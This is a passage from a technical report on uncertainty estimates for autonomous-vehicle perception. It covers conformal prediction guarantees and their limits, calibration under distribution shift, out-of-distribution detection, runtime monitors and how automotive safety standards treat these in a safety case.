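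Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails outside its intended conditions, so if 0.05% of its use falls there, only 0.15% is left for failures everywhere else. If 0.1% of the test labels may be wrong, the model must have fewer than 64 misses in the original test, rather than fewer than 149. Label errors can be estimated by having several people label the same images. The 0.05% is harder to support because the test images all come from inside the intended conditions. Kläs and colleagues would base it partly on expert judgement, so the reliability of the bound depends on how accurate the experts' guess is about situations outside the test.

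### The price of a low error rate

An error rate of 10% is far too high for most safety functions. For an error rate of one in a million, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the score with rank 0.999999 × (n + 1), rounded up. With n = 999 calibration cases, this is the 1,000th smallest score, which does not exist. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold to infinity in this situation. The range then includes every possible distance, so it is always correct but gives the car no useful information.

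The rule needs at least 999,999 calibration cases to give a finite range. With exactly that many, it uses the largest score, so a single wrongly labelled image can set the width of the range for every pedestrian. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) tested the method with leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it failed to deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses would require.

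A wrapper needs many cases in each group to establish a low error rate. If a group has no errors in 3,000 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The same limit at 99.99% confidence takes about 9,200 cases without an error. A limit of one in a million at 95% confidence takes 3 million cases without an error in each group, so a tree with 20 groups needs 60 million.

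A limit of one wrong output in 1,000 is also weaker than it may seem, since it allows 36 an hour at ten images a second. Most would do no harm, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next. The developer therefore can't multiply the probabilities for each image to get a much lower rate of missing the pedestrian throughout the car's approach.

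The conformal guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so a range based on one small set can contain the truth much less often than guaranteed. Nine cases are enough for a 10% error rate, and the range then uses the largest of the nine scores. But about 13% of such sets (0.8⁹) give a range that contains the truth in fewer than 80% of future cases. With 999 cases, nearly all sets give a range that contains the truth in 88% to 92% of future cases. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee for the single predictor a developer has.

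### Why no method can guarantee every case

Conformal prediction also averages over pedestrians. Suppose 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. If the ranges contain the true distance for 94.7% of the others and for none of the wheelchair users, the average is still 90%. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that the groups with poor coverage are often the ones that matter most. When Taylor and colleagues used one threshold for all weather, their detector missed 25% of objects in fog, exceeding the 20% limit.

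A developer would rather have the 90% guarantee hold for every image. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can achieve this without further assumptions, except by giving infinitely wide ranges. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the result in a new way. The argument starts with one image and two possible worlds. In the first, the network's error on images like this one is about a metre, as it is elsewhere. The second is identical except that the true distance is very far from the estimate for images extremely similar to this one, which make up a billionth of traffic.

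A set of 999 calibration cases has a 99.9999% chance of containing none of these images, so the developer would see the same data and calculate the same range in both worlds. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, the range has to include the wildly different distance. Since that distance could be anything, the range has to include every possible distance. It has to be just as wide in the first world, because the developer can't tell from the data which world is real.

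Assuming that similar images have similar errors would rule out the second world. This assumption is reasonable for many physical quantities but hard to defend for a learned component, whose output can change greatly after a small change in the input.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. This crude solution produces very wide ranges, but they proved that no method can do essentially better.

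Guarantees are easier to give for groups chosen in advance. The developer can calibrate separately for fog, night or wheelchair users if there are enough cases of each. A wrapper's decision tree instead chooses its groups from data. Jöckel and colleagues found that combining a wrapper with conformal prediction produced prediction sets that adapted better to individual cases than either method alone. Within each group, though, the guarantee holds only on average.

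The average error rate alone limits how many cases can have a high error probability. If the overall error rate is 10%, at most 20% of cases can have an error probability of 50% or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) develops bounds of this type and tightens them by estimating how much the coverage varies from case to case. These bounds don't identify which cases have a high error probability.

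Engineers can't calibrate separately for a triggering condition they haven't thought of, such as ice on a truck. If the calibration cases are a random sample of traffic, errors caused by the ice still count towards the average in the right proportion, just as false brakings with unknown causes count in a test drive. But when the car follows an icy truck, a wrapper that splits only on rain and distance applies the same limit as for any other truck at the same distance in the same weather, so the limit doesn't make the car leave a longer gap.

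## How uncertainty estimates behave on unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty estimate computed from the camera image might still rise for an icy truck, even if nobody thought to give ice its own group. But the estimate is also learned in training, and the car needs it most in situations with few or no training examples, where there is little evidence of how wrong the model will be.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks. If the features it learned match some features of a dog, it may confidently classify the dog as a truck, because its training did not require it to learn what separates dogs from vehicles.

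A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The shift may be a change in familiar conditions, such as more rain, or something new, such as an animal the model has no class for.

### Calibration on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates on inputs that differ from the training data. They trained classifiers on two collections of clean photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the expected calibration error across the 80 distorted versions. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

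| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method's calibration got worse as distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild distortions, but the temperature that suits clean images is too low for badly blurred ones. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

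The results were worse for entirely new kinds of input. Most of the methods gave high confidence when a network trained on handwritten digits received images of something else. In another test, networks trained to classify ten types of bacteria from their DNA also received sequences from 60 other types. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

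### Newer driving models and large pretrained models

Ensembles have not shown this advantage in every driving task. *Query2Uncertainty* tested one camera-based detector and one lidar-based detector. On clean data, an ensemble of six camera detectors had a calibration error of 9.1%, compared with 8.6% for a single uncorrected detector, and the ensemble was also less accurate. The step that merges the six sets of boxes tended to combine neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones in a row.

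Correcting the scores afterwards worked much better. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic curve for each class of object, using clean data. They also tried a version that adjusts the confidence using an estimate of how common an object's internal features were among correct detections in training. They tested both methods on ten kinds of artificial corruption. They also tested the camera detector on a move from Boston to Singapore.

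| Calibration error | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted | Camera, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| Isotonic curves | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic curves with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

The correction helps much less on corrupted data, but the corrected detectors are still better calibrated there than the uncorrected ones are on clean data. Adding density made little difference on corrupted data but a larger difference in Singapore. These figures do not include missed pedestrians.

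*End-to-end* models turn camera images directly into a driving path. *SUPER-AD* (2025) shows cases in which overconfident predictions misled such a planner. *Fail2Drive* (2026) measures the effect of unfamiliar scenes more cleanly by pairing each simulated route that contains a shift, meaning something unfamiliar, with a route at the same place that doesn't. According to *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it has 100 such pairs, with shifts that include crossing animals and a completely blocked road. *Fail2Drive* scores driving, but researchers could also use the pairs to check whether a model's uncertainty rises on the shifted route.

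Some researchers instead adjust the model while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on five models, with strong noise added to their camera images. For one model, the number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four, but there were only ten routes. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score. In a separate error analysis, adaptation made results worse in some scenarios.

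Large pretrained models have improved in some of these tests. *M-PFT* (2026) tuned a model pretrained on images and text together, and tested it on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. Tuning reduced the average calibration error from 3.9% to 2.0%. Pretraining does not protect against severe shifts, though. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted to ordinary images helped under mild distortion but could worsen calibration under severe shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model for satellite images had a calibration error of 40.0% under heavy cloud, and 40.3% after temperature scaling. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain far from its data, roughly halved the overconfidence.

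Language models have a related problem even when their input is undamaged. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that the models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. These errors can cancel out when averaged over easy and hard questions, so a model may appear calibrated until the questions get harder. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics improved calibration on general knowledge questions, though not perfectly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones are not always better.

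### Detecting an unfamiliar input

A developer can also add a detector that only has to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The usual detectors use one of four signals.

The first is distance. Before a network picks a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers called *features*. The detector measures how far these lie from the average features of the nearest class in the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* scales this by how much the features normally vary. If a feature averages 10 for pedestrians with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away.

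Density detectors use a model of how probable each input is under the training data, and flag the improbable ones.

The *energy score* uses the network's outputs z before they become probabilities:

score = ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between a model's outputs. With two classes, outputs of 10 and 2 give the first class a probability of 99.97%, and so do outputs of 3 and −5. The energy score also depends on how high the outputs are. It is about 10 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so a detector could flag the input that produced the second pair.

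Finally, a detector can use the disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

Researchers usually score detectors by the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Another measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar ones pass. For 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that on average over 60% of unfamiliar inputs passed detectors based on the networks' outputs, including the energy score.

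Each signal can fail for a different reason. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the distance detector's AUROC was only 0.537. Density measures how common an input is among familiar data, but detecting an unfamiliar input requires judging whether it is more likely to come from elsewhere, which also depends on what the unfamiliar data look like. Disagreement between networks shrinks as the training set grows, because they become more confident in the same answer, but unfamiliar objects can still appear on the road.

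Larger models reduce these errors slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest comparison.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Detectors of strange objects on the road have improved considerably. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that older methods based on confidence or distance score below 15 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms. Newer methods often use models pretrained on images and text, which have learned about far more objects than a driving dataset contains. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8 out of 100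 on one benchmark for how well its method's scores pick out anomalous pixels.

The best score on another benchmark, RoadAnomaly, is 95.2, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), but the benchmark contains only 60 images. If a detector found the strange object in all of them, the zero-event rule would give an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate, and that bound would apply only to objects drawn from the same source as the benchmark's.

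The choice of examples matters as much as their number. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but it failed to do so with hamsters and mice. A benchmark made up mostly of bottles would have overstated how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. *Monitizer* (2024) warns more generally that a detector that performs well on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another.

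Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can also make a model worse at its main task. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give uncertain predictions on such examples, its accuracy on distorted images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. This matters for vehicles because recognising a pedestrian in rain is more useful than reporting the rain as unfamiliar.

### When detection is learnable

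Better benchmarks can't fully solve this, because no detector can work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues prove several versions of this result in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection *learnable* if a single method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the theory allows.

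The first obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar objects can look identical. A black plastic bag, which is in the training data, might produce exactly the same image as a black rock, which isn't. The best rule is to treat such images as familiar if nearly all of them on the road show bags, and as unfamiliar if nearly all show rocks. The training data are the same in both cases because they contain only the bags, so no method can choose the right rule in both.

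Unfamiliar images can be impossible to detect even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. A finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar image could fall in any of them. A detector that treats the gaps as familiar will miss that image, but treating them as unfamiliar will cause false alarms when images of ordinary traffic fall there.

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that make detection possible, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend them. They ask only that the error eventually become small, without requiring that one amount of data be enough for every case. Detection remains impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, but further assumptions help:

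| Assumption in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Can the amount of data be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates the two | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| The probability of one of the two varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs have a continuous distribution over a region without dents or holes | Yes | No |

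The simplest detector relies on a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar input is more than one unit away from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within one unit of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region may take an enormous number of examples. If each feature is divided into ten steps, three features give 1,000 combinations to cover, and ten give 10 billion.

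A minimum distance is plausible for a horse on a motorway, if the features represent animals at all. It is much less plausible for a thin sheet of clear ice on a truck, because the ice changes only a few pixels of an ordinary image.

These theorems cover the worst case, and actual roads may present easier ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that this could be why existing detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design detectors for particular circumstances rather than one for all of them. To choose a detector, a developer needs some idea of which unfamiliar inputs the car will meet.

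### Inputs that look ordinary

For safety, it may be more useful to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones than familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Metal overpasses like those that triggered false braking in the Nissan Rogue are fairly common on American roads, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs could have classified one as normal while the car braked for it. A truck loaded with carousel horses looks very strange, but a car that identifies it as a truck can follow it safely. A horse running across the motorway looks strange and may also cause an error.

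Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore propose judging a *runtime monitor* by the errors it catches. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the system in operation and triggers a safer response when necessary. Their experiments showed that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that these scores did not identify the monitor best at catching errors.

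In an invented example, 40 of 10,000 scenes look unusual, and the car misjudges ten of these and 30 of the ordinary scenes. A perfect detector of unusual scenes would have an AUROC of 1 but would catch only ten of the car's 40 errors.

Catching errors directly is a better goal, but the developer still needs examples of errors to test the monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training data usually contain some inputs the model gets wrong. The developer can start with these, but errors caused by an undiscovered flaw may not resemble them.

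### Conformal prediction after the traffic changes

The guarantee of conformal prediction holds even for a poor model, but a distribution shift breaks the exchangeability it depends on.

Coverage can fall even when only the proportions of familiar cases change. Suppose a car's predicted distance ranges contain the true distance for 95% of pedestrians on dry roads and 70% on wet ones. If 20% of calibration cases are wet, overall coverage is 90%. In a winter when 60% of cases are wet, it falls to 80%, although the model is no worse on either kind of road. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports such a failure with tissue images when only the label proportions were changed. Coverage also failed when the images came from a different source.

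*Reweighting* corrects for a known change in proportions. In the winter example, wet cases become three times as common and dry cases half as common, so each wet calibration case gets a weight of 3 and each dry one a weight of 0.5. The cutoff is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new case. The developer has to know the new proportions and assume that errors on wet roads in winter resemble those on wet roads in the calibration data. Reweighting can't correct for snow if the calibration data contain no snowy cases.

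Sometimes the developer knows which groups of inputs a system will encounter but not their proportions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested mixtures of 26 groups of images. Standard conformal prediction fell below its target coverage in some mixtures, while three adapted methods met the target in all of them. Calibrating for the worst group also met the target, but produced prediction sets far larger than necessary.

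*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an upper limit on the loss of coverage when the developer chooses the weights on the calibration cases in advance. Each calibration case has a distance, from 0 to 1, that measures how much the distribution of the errors would change if that case and the new one swapped places. The loss of coverage is at most the weighted sum of these distances. If the distance is 0.02 for recent cases and 0.3 for older ones, splitting the weight equally between the two groups limits the loss to 16 percentage points. Putting 90% of the weight on the recent cases lowers that limit to about 5 points. Someone still has to estimate the distances, which is hard without data from the new conditions.

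Another repair is to widen the ranges. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes a limit on how much the errors can grow. If each error on the road can be matched with a calibration error that differs from it by at most 0.5 metres, adding 0.5 metres to the range keeps the guarantee. The paper also discusses a model of shift in which a small share of cases may change arbitrarily. If that share is 1%, the developer has to calibrate for 91% coverage to guarantee 90%. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, the share would have to be below one in a million, but the developer doesn't know the probability of meeting something entirely new.

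The developer also cannot tell from the model how far the data have shifted. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used data from the COVID-19 pandemic, found only a weak relationship between how heavily a model relied on a few features and how far the data had shifted.

*Adaptive updating* needs no such knowledge in advance. One version widens the range by 9 cm on each side whenever it misses the true distance, and narrows it by 1 cm whenever it contains it. After T estimates with M misses, the range has grown on each side by

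9M − (T − M) = 10M − T centimetres

so the share of misses is

M ÷ T = 10% + growth ÷ (10T)

If the range has grown by 5 metres after 10,000 estimates, the car has missed 10.5% of the time, regardless of how the traffic changed. But the car must learn the true distance soon after each estimate, and it never does for a pedestrian it fails to detect. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. If the range suddenly needs to grow by 1.5 metres because of snow, that takes at least 17 misses, and even the first could lead to a collision.

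### A monitor need not catch everything

A monitor with these failures can still be useful. A car that slows down in half of the unfamiliar situations it meets may be safer than one that never does. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found some support for this in simulation, where a simple rule based on a planner's uncertainty raised its driving score by 1.7%.

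Whether a monitor makes the car safer depends on how often it raises false alarms on the road, which AUROC doesn't measure. If 400 of a million scenes are unfamiliar, and one in ten of those ends in a collision without a monitor, there will be 40 collisions. A monitor that catches half of the unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others produces 200 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

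Suppose the car brakes hard at every alarm. If 5% of false brakings lead to a rear-end collision, as in the earlier example, the monitor prevents at most 20 collisions and causes about 500. If the car only eases off the accelerator, the monitor might prevent ten collisions, and it would cause one if one in 10,000 false alarms led to a collision. The total number of collisions would then fall from 40 to 31, even though 98% of the alarms are false.

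A monitor with many false alarms can still be worth having if the response to each alarm is gentle. The developer can count the false alarms on ordinary test drives. The share of dangerous situations that the monitor detects is much harder to measure, because it depends on inputs that nobody has collected.

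## How an uncertainty estimate enters a vehicle safety case

A carmaker that relies on a monitor has to state how many errors remain with the monitor running and give evidence for that figure. In the safety case, an uncertainty estimate can trigger an alarm during the drive, support a claim about a component's error rate, or measure confidence in the safety case's own argument. These uses are easy to confuse because each produces numbers between 0 and 1.

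### Three meanings of 95%

Suppose the figure 95% appears three times in the safety case for a pedestrian detector. The car slows down whenever the detector's confidence drops below 95%. In tests, the detector found 95% of pedestrians in rain. An assessor is 95% confident that the detector is good enough for city streets.

The number that triggers the alarm doesn't have to be a true probability. Any number that reliably drops before an error would work, even if all its values were too high. The detection rate describes many encounters, so estimating it requires a representative sample. The assessor's confidence is a judgment about a claim that is either true or false for this detector, and checking such judgments requires following up many of them.

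Evidence that supports one use of an uncertainty estimate can be worthless for another. For example, the scores can be perfectly calibrated and still never trigger an alarm at the right moment.

Calibrated estimates do help with claims about error rates. The invented wrapper limits from earlier were 0.1% for near pedestrians in dry weather, 1.4% for near pedestrians in rain, 6.3% for far pedestrians in dry weather and 25% for far pedestrians in rain. If these groups make up 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of encounters in a city, the weighted limit is about 2.5%. In a wetter city with shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, it is about 3.7%. The developer can calculate the second figure without a new test if rain affects the camera the same way in both cities.

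### What the standards require

ISO 21448 discusses machine learning in section D.2 of an annex that contains guidance but no requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, builds on that section with guidance on setting safety requirements for learned components, analysing them and producing evidence. It covers both AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned monitor as well as the detector.

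In the introduction, ISO explains that it can't give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document instead sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project has to write for itself. One section covers deriving requirements "to manage uncertainty". The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 lists calibration and uncertainty quantification as one of nine training measures in an informative annex. Informative annexes aren't binding, so a developer may leave calibration out.

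According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the requirements for an AI system from sources that include the safety requirements vehicle engineers have assigned to it, the definition of its inputs, and insufficiencies found in operation. Werling and colleagues object that the document assumes the hardest step has already been done, which is to break the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. They say this has not been done for Level 3 systems.

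BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example by Richard Hawkins of the University of York. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a stop-sign detector from its requirements to its tests. Vehicle engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this and the car's braking distance they derive limits for the detector:

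- It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It may report a sign that isn't there in at most 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

An assessor can check these limits, but the first, which applies to frames, does not distinguish a sign missed in a few frames from a sign missed entirely. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten a second. A detector could meet the limit as worded by missing each sign in about three of those frames, or by finding 19 signs in every frame and missing the twentieth in all of them. Only a sign missed in every frame counts against the limit per 1,000 miles.

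Hawkins then merges the three limits into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common measure for detectors accounts for missed objects, false detections and how well the boxes fit. The detector has to reach 0.90 in every combination of four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of lighting, three of sign obstruction and three of sign damage, up to 1,728 combinations in all. With 43 classes of sign, there are about 74,000 cases to cover. The dataset has about 52,000 images, so synthetic rain, fog and glare fill some of the gaps.

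None of these requirements concerns the detector's uncertainty. Mean average precision depends on how the scores rank the detections, not on their values, so temperature scaling would leave it practically unchanged. A badly overconfident detector and a well-calibrated one could both reach 0.90. The example does include a simple alarm, in that the software that prepares the images can reject those that are too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state. The car may also need an alarm for fog. The chosen model maintains 0.90 only up to the middle of the haze scale, and Hawkins suggests that vehicle engineers may have to limit the function to a certain level of fog, which the car would then have to recognise.

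ISO/PAS 8800 contains requirements in the strict sense, worded with "shall", and Hawkins lists many of them. For example, every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria, and if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developer must report this to the vehicle engineers. An assessor can check whether the criteria and the report exist. The developer still has to argue how low the error rate must be and how good an uncertainty estimate must be before the car may rely on it.

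*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the German standards institute DIN as DIN SPEC 92005, deals directly with uncertainty. One clause gives requirements and recommendations on topics such as statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, and an annex lists ways to measure calibration. The document is not specific to vehicles, and its two examples are recognizing traffic signs and landing a drone.

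An international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, entered the work programme on 6 August 2024 and was still at that early stage in June 2026. Its planned clauses closely resemble the German ones. The proposal, which BSI put out for comment, gives two reasons for the project: training data often can't represent the whole domain of use, and users need "objectively verifiable criteria".

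A second project, TS 22440, covers functional safety and AI across industries. According to DIN, part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. BSI describes part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples. The comment period for this committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

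| Document | Status | Content relevant to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, annex D.2 | Published in 2022 | Guidance on machine learning |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Requirements for the process and the argument, with calibration in an informative annex |
| BSI's worked example | Published in January 2025 | Illustrative limits on errors, none on calibration |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Published in March 2024 | Requirements and recommendations, including calibration |
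| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Registered project | Guidance and requirements planned |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development, part 3 a committee draft | Requirements, guidance and examples planned in separate parts |

A developer can already write a checkable requirement for the stop-sign detector, such as "Among detections with a stated error probability below 1%, at most 1% are wrong in each listed weather condition, shown with 95% confidence." By the zero-event rule, the developer would then need about 300 such detections without an error in each condition.

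### Five claims behind a monitor

A safety case that relies on a monitor needs more than evidence of calibration. It has to establish five claims, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is valid in the stated domain | Labelled cases from every listed condition | Rare combinations have too few cases |
| The car recognises when it leaves that domain | Tests at the boundary and beyond it | Clear ice on a truck looks like an ordinary truck |
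| The monitor flags enough errors, early enough | Recorded errors with the time of each alarm | The alarm comes too late to brake |
| The fallback is safe | Track tests and simulation | The car stops with a truck close behind |
| False alarms are tolerable | Alarm counts on ordinary drives | Frequent braking causes collisions |

The time limit can be tight. A car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car has 8 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, to detect the problem and start braking. At ten images a second, an uncertainty estimate that needs six images to rise is too slow, and the developer has to count its alarm as a miss.

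The monitor also can't rely on the detector's boxes, because a missed pedestrian has no box. It has to evaluate the whole image or compare it with data from another sensor. Even then, an alarm usually doesn't include the pedestrian's location, so the car can slow down or stop but can't steer around the person.

ISO 26262 has a related idea for faults, where an independent *safety mechanism* must catch a large enough share of failures, called its *diagnostic coverage*. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes treating a runtime monitor for AI as such a mechanism, with a record that links each safety goal to a formal specification and to the monitor's verdicts. Independence is the difficult part for uncertainty estimates. If a network computes its uncertainty from the same features that led it to overlook the pedestrian, the uncertainty estimate may well be wrong at the same time.

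### How a few unfamiliar encounters dominate

Suppose that a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the monitor flags 95% of these misses. The remaining rate is

1/1,000 × 5% = 5 in 100,000

Now suppose that 1% of encounters are unfamiliar. The detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in them, and the monitor flags only half of those misses. They add

1% × 10% × 50% = 50 in 100,000

| Per 100,000 encounters | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
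|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 94 | 50 | 144 |
| Missed and not flagged | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The remaining rate is eleven times what the developer calculated from familiar cases, and the monitor's coverage is 72% instead of 95%. Flagging 99% of the misses involving familiar pedestrians would only reduce the total from 55 to 51, while flagging 90% of the unfamiliar misses would reduce it to 15.

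These figures assume that the fallback always works. If one in ten flagged misses still ends badly because the car slows too little or too late, the total rises by 14 to about 69. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would also produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside its 144 correct ones, so the car's response has to be gentle.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor flags at least 95% of misses, a developer needs 59 misses, all of them flagged. At one miss per 1,000 pedestrians, collecting them takes about 59,000 encounters. Directly testing that unflagged misses occur at most 5 times in 100,000 encounters takes about 60,000 encounters without one. As with false predictions and false braking, splitting the claim doesn't meaningfully reduce the testing required unless the developer can collect misses faster, from recordings or deliberately difficult scenes.

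If the 59,000 encounters were a random sample of customers' traffic, they would include about 590 unfamiliar ones, of which about 30 would be unflagged misses. The test would fail, and the developer would discover the problem without having to know in advance what was unfamiliar. The faster methods lose this protection because recordings and staged scenes contain what somebody already thought worth collecting, so they tend to confirm the 5 and leave out the 50. Somebody also has to find the misses in the road data, by labelling images or using a better sensor, because the detector missed them and the monitor didn't flag them.

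The coverage figure also applies only to one version of the detector. Suppose the monitor flags 95 of the detector's 100 misses, and retraining then eliminates 50 of those 95. The detector now has half as many misses, but the monitor's coverage has fallen from 95% to 90% because the five unflagged misses remain.

### Subjective logic

The figures for unfamiliar encounters will rest on little data, and a plain percentage doesn't show this. A detector that found one pedestrian out of four has the same detection rate as one that found 1,000 out of 4,000. *Subjective logic*, a method of reasoning with uncertain beliefs, shows the difference by splitting each judgment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An *opinion* consists of these three numbers and a *base rate*, the probability assumed when there is no evidence.

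With r successes, s failures and the usual prior weight of 2, belief is r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief is s ÷ (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). Evidential networks use the same formula for uncertainty.

If a detector finds 5 people in fog at dawn or dusk and misses 17, belief is 5/24 = 0.21, disbelief is 17/24 = 0.71 and uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.08. The expected detection rate is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, that gives 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.25, or 25%.

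This is ordinary Bayesian statistics in another notation. Adding one success and one failure to the counts gives the same 25%, (5 + 1) ÷ (22 + 2). Werling and colleagues similarly added one to each sensor's misses. The opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true detection rate, which here has a 95% probability of being between about 10% and 44%.

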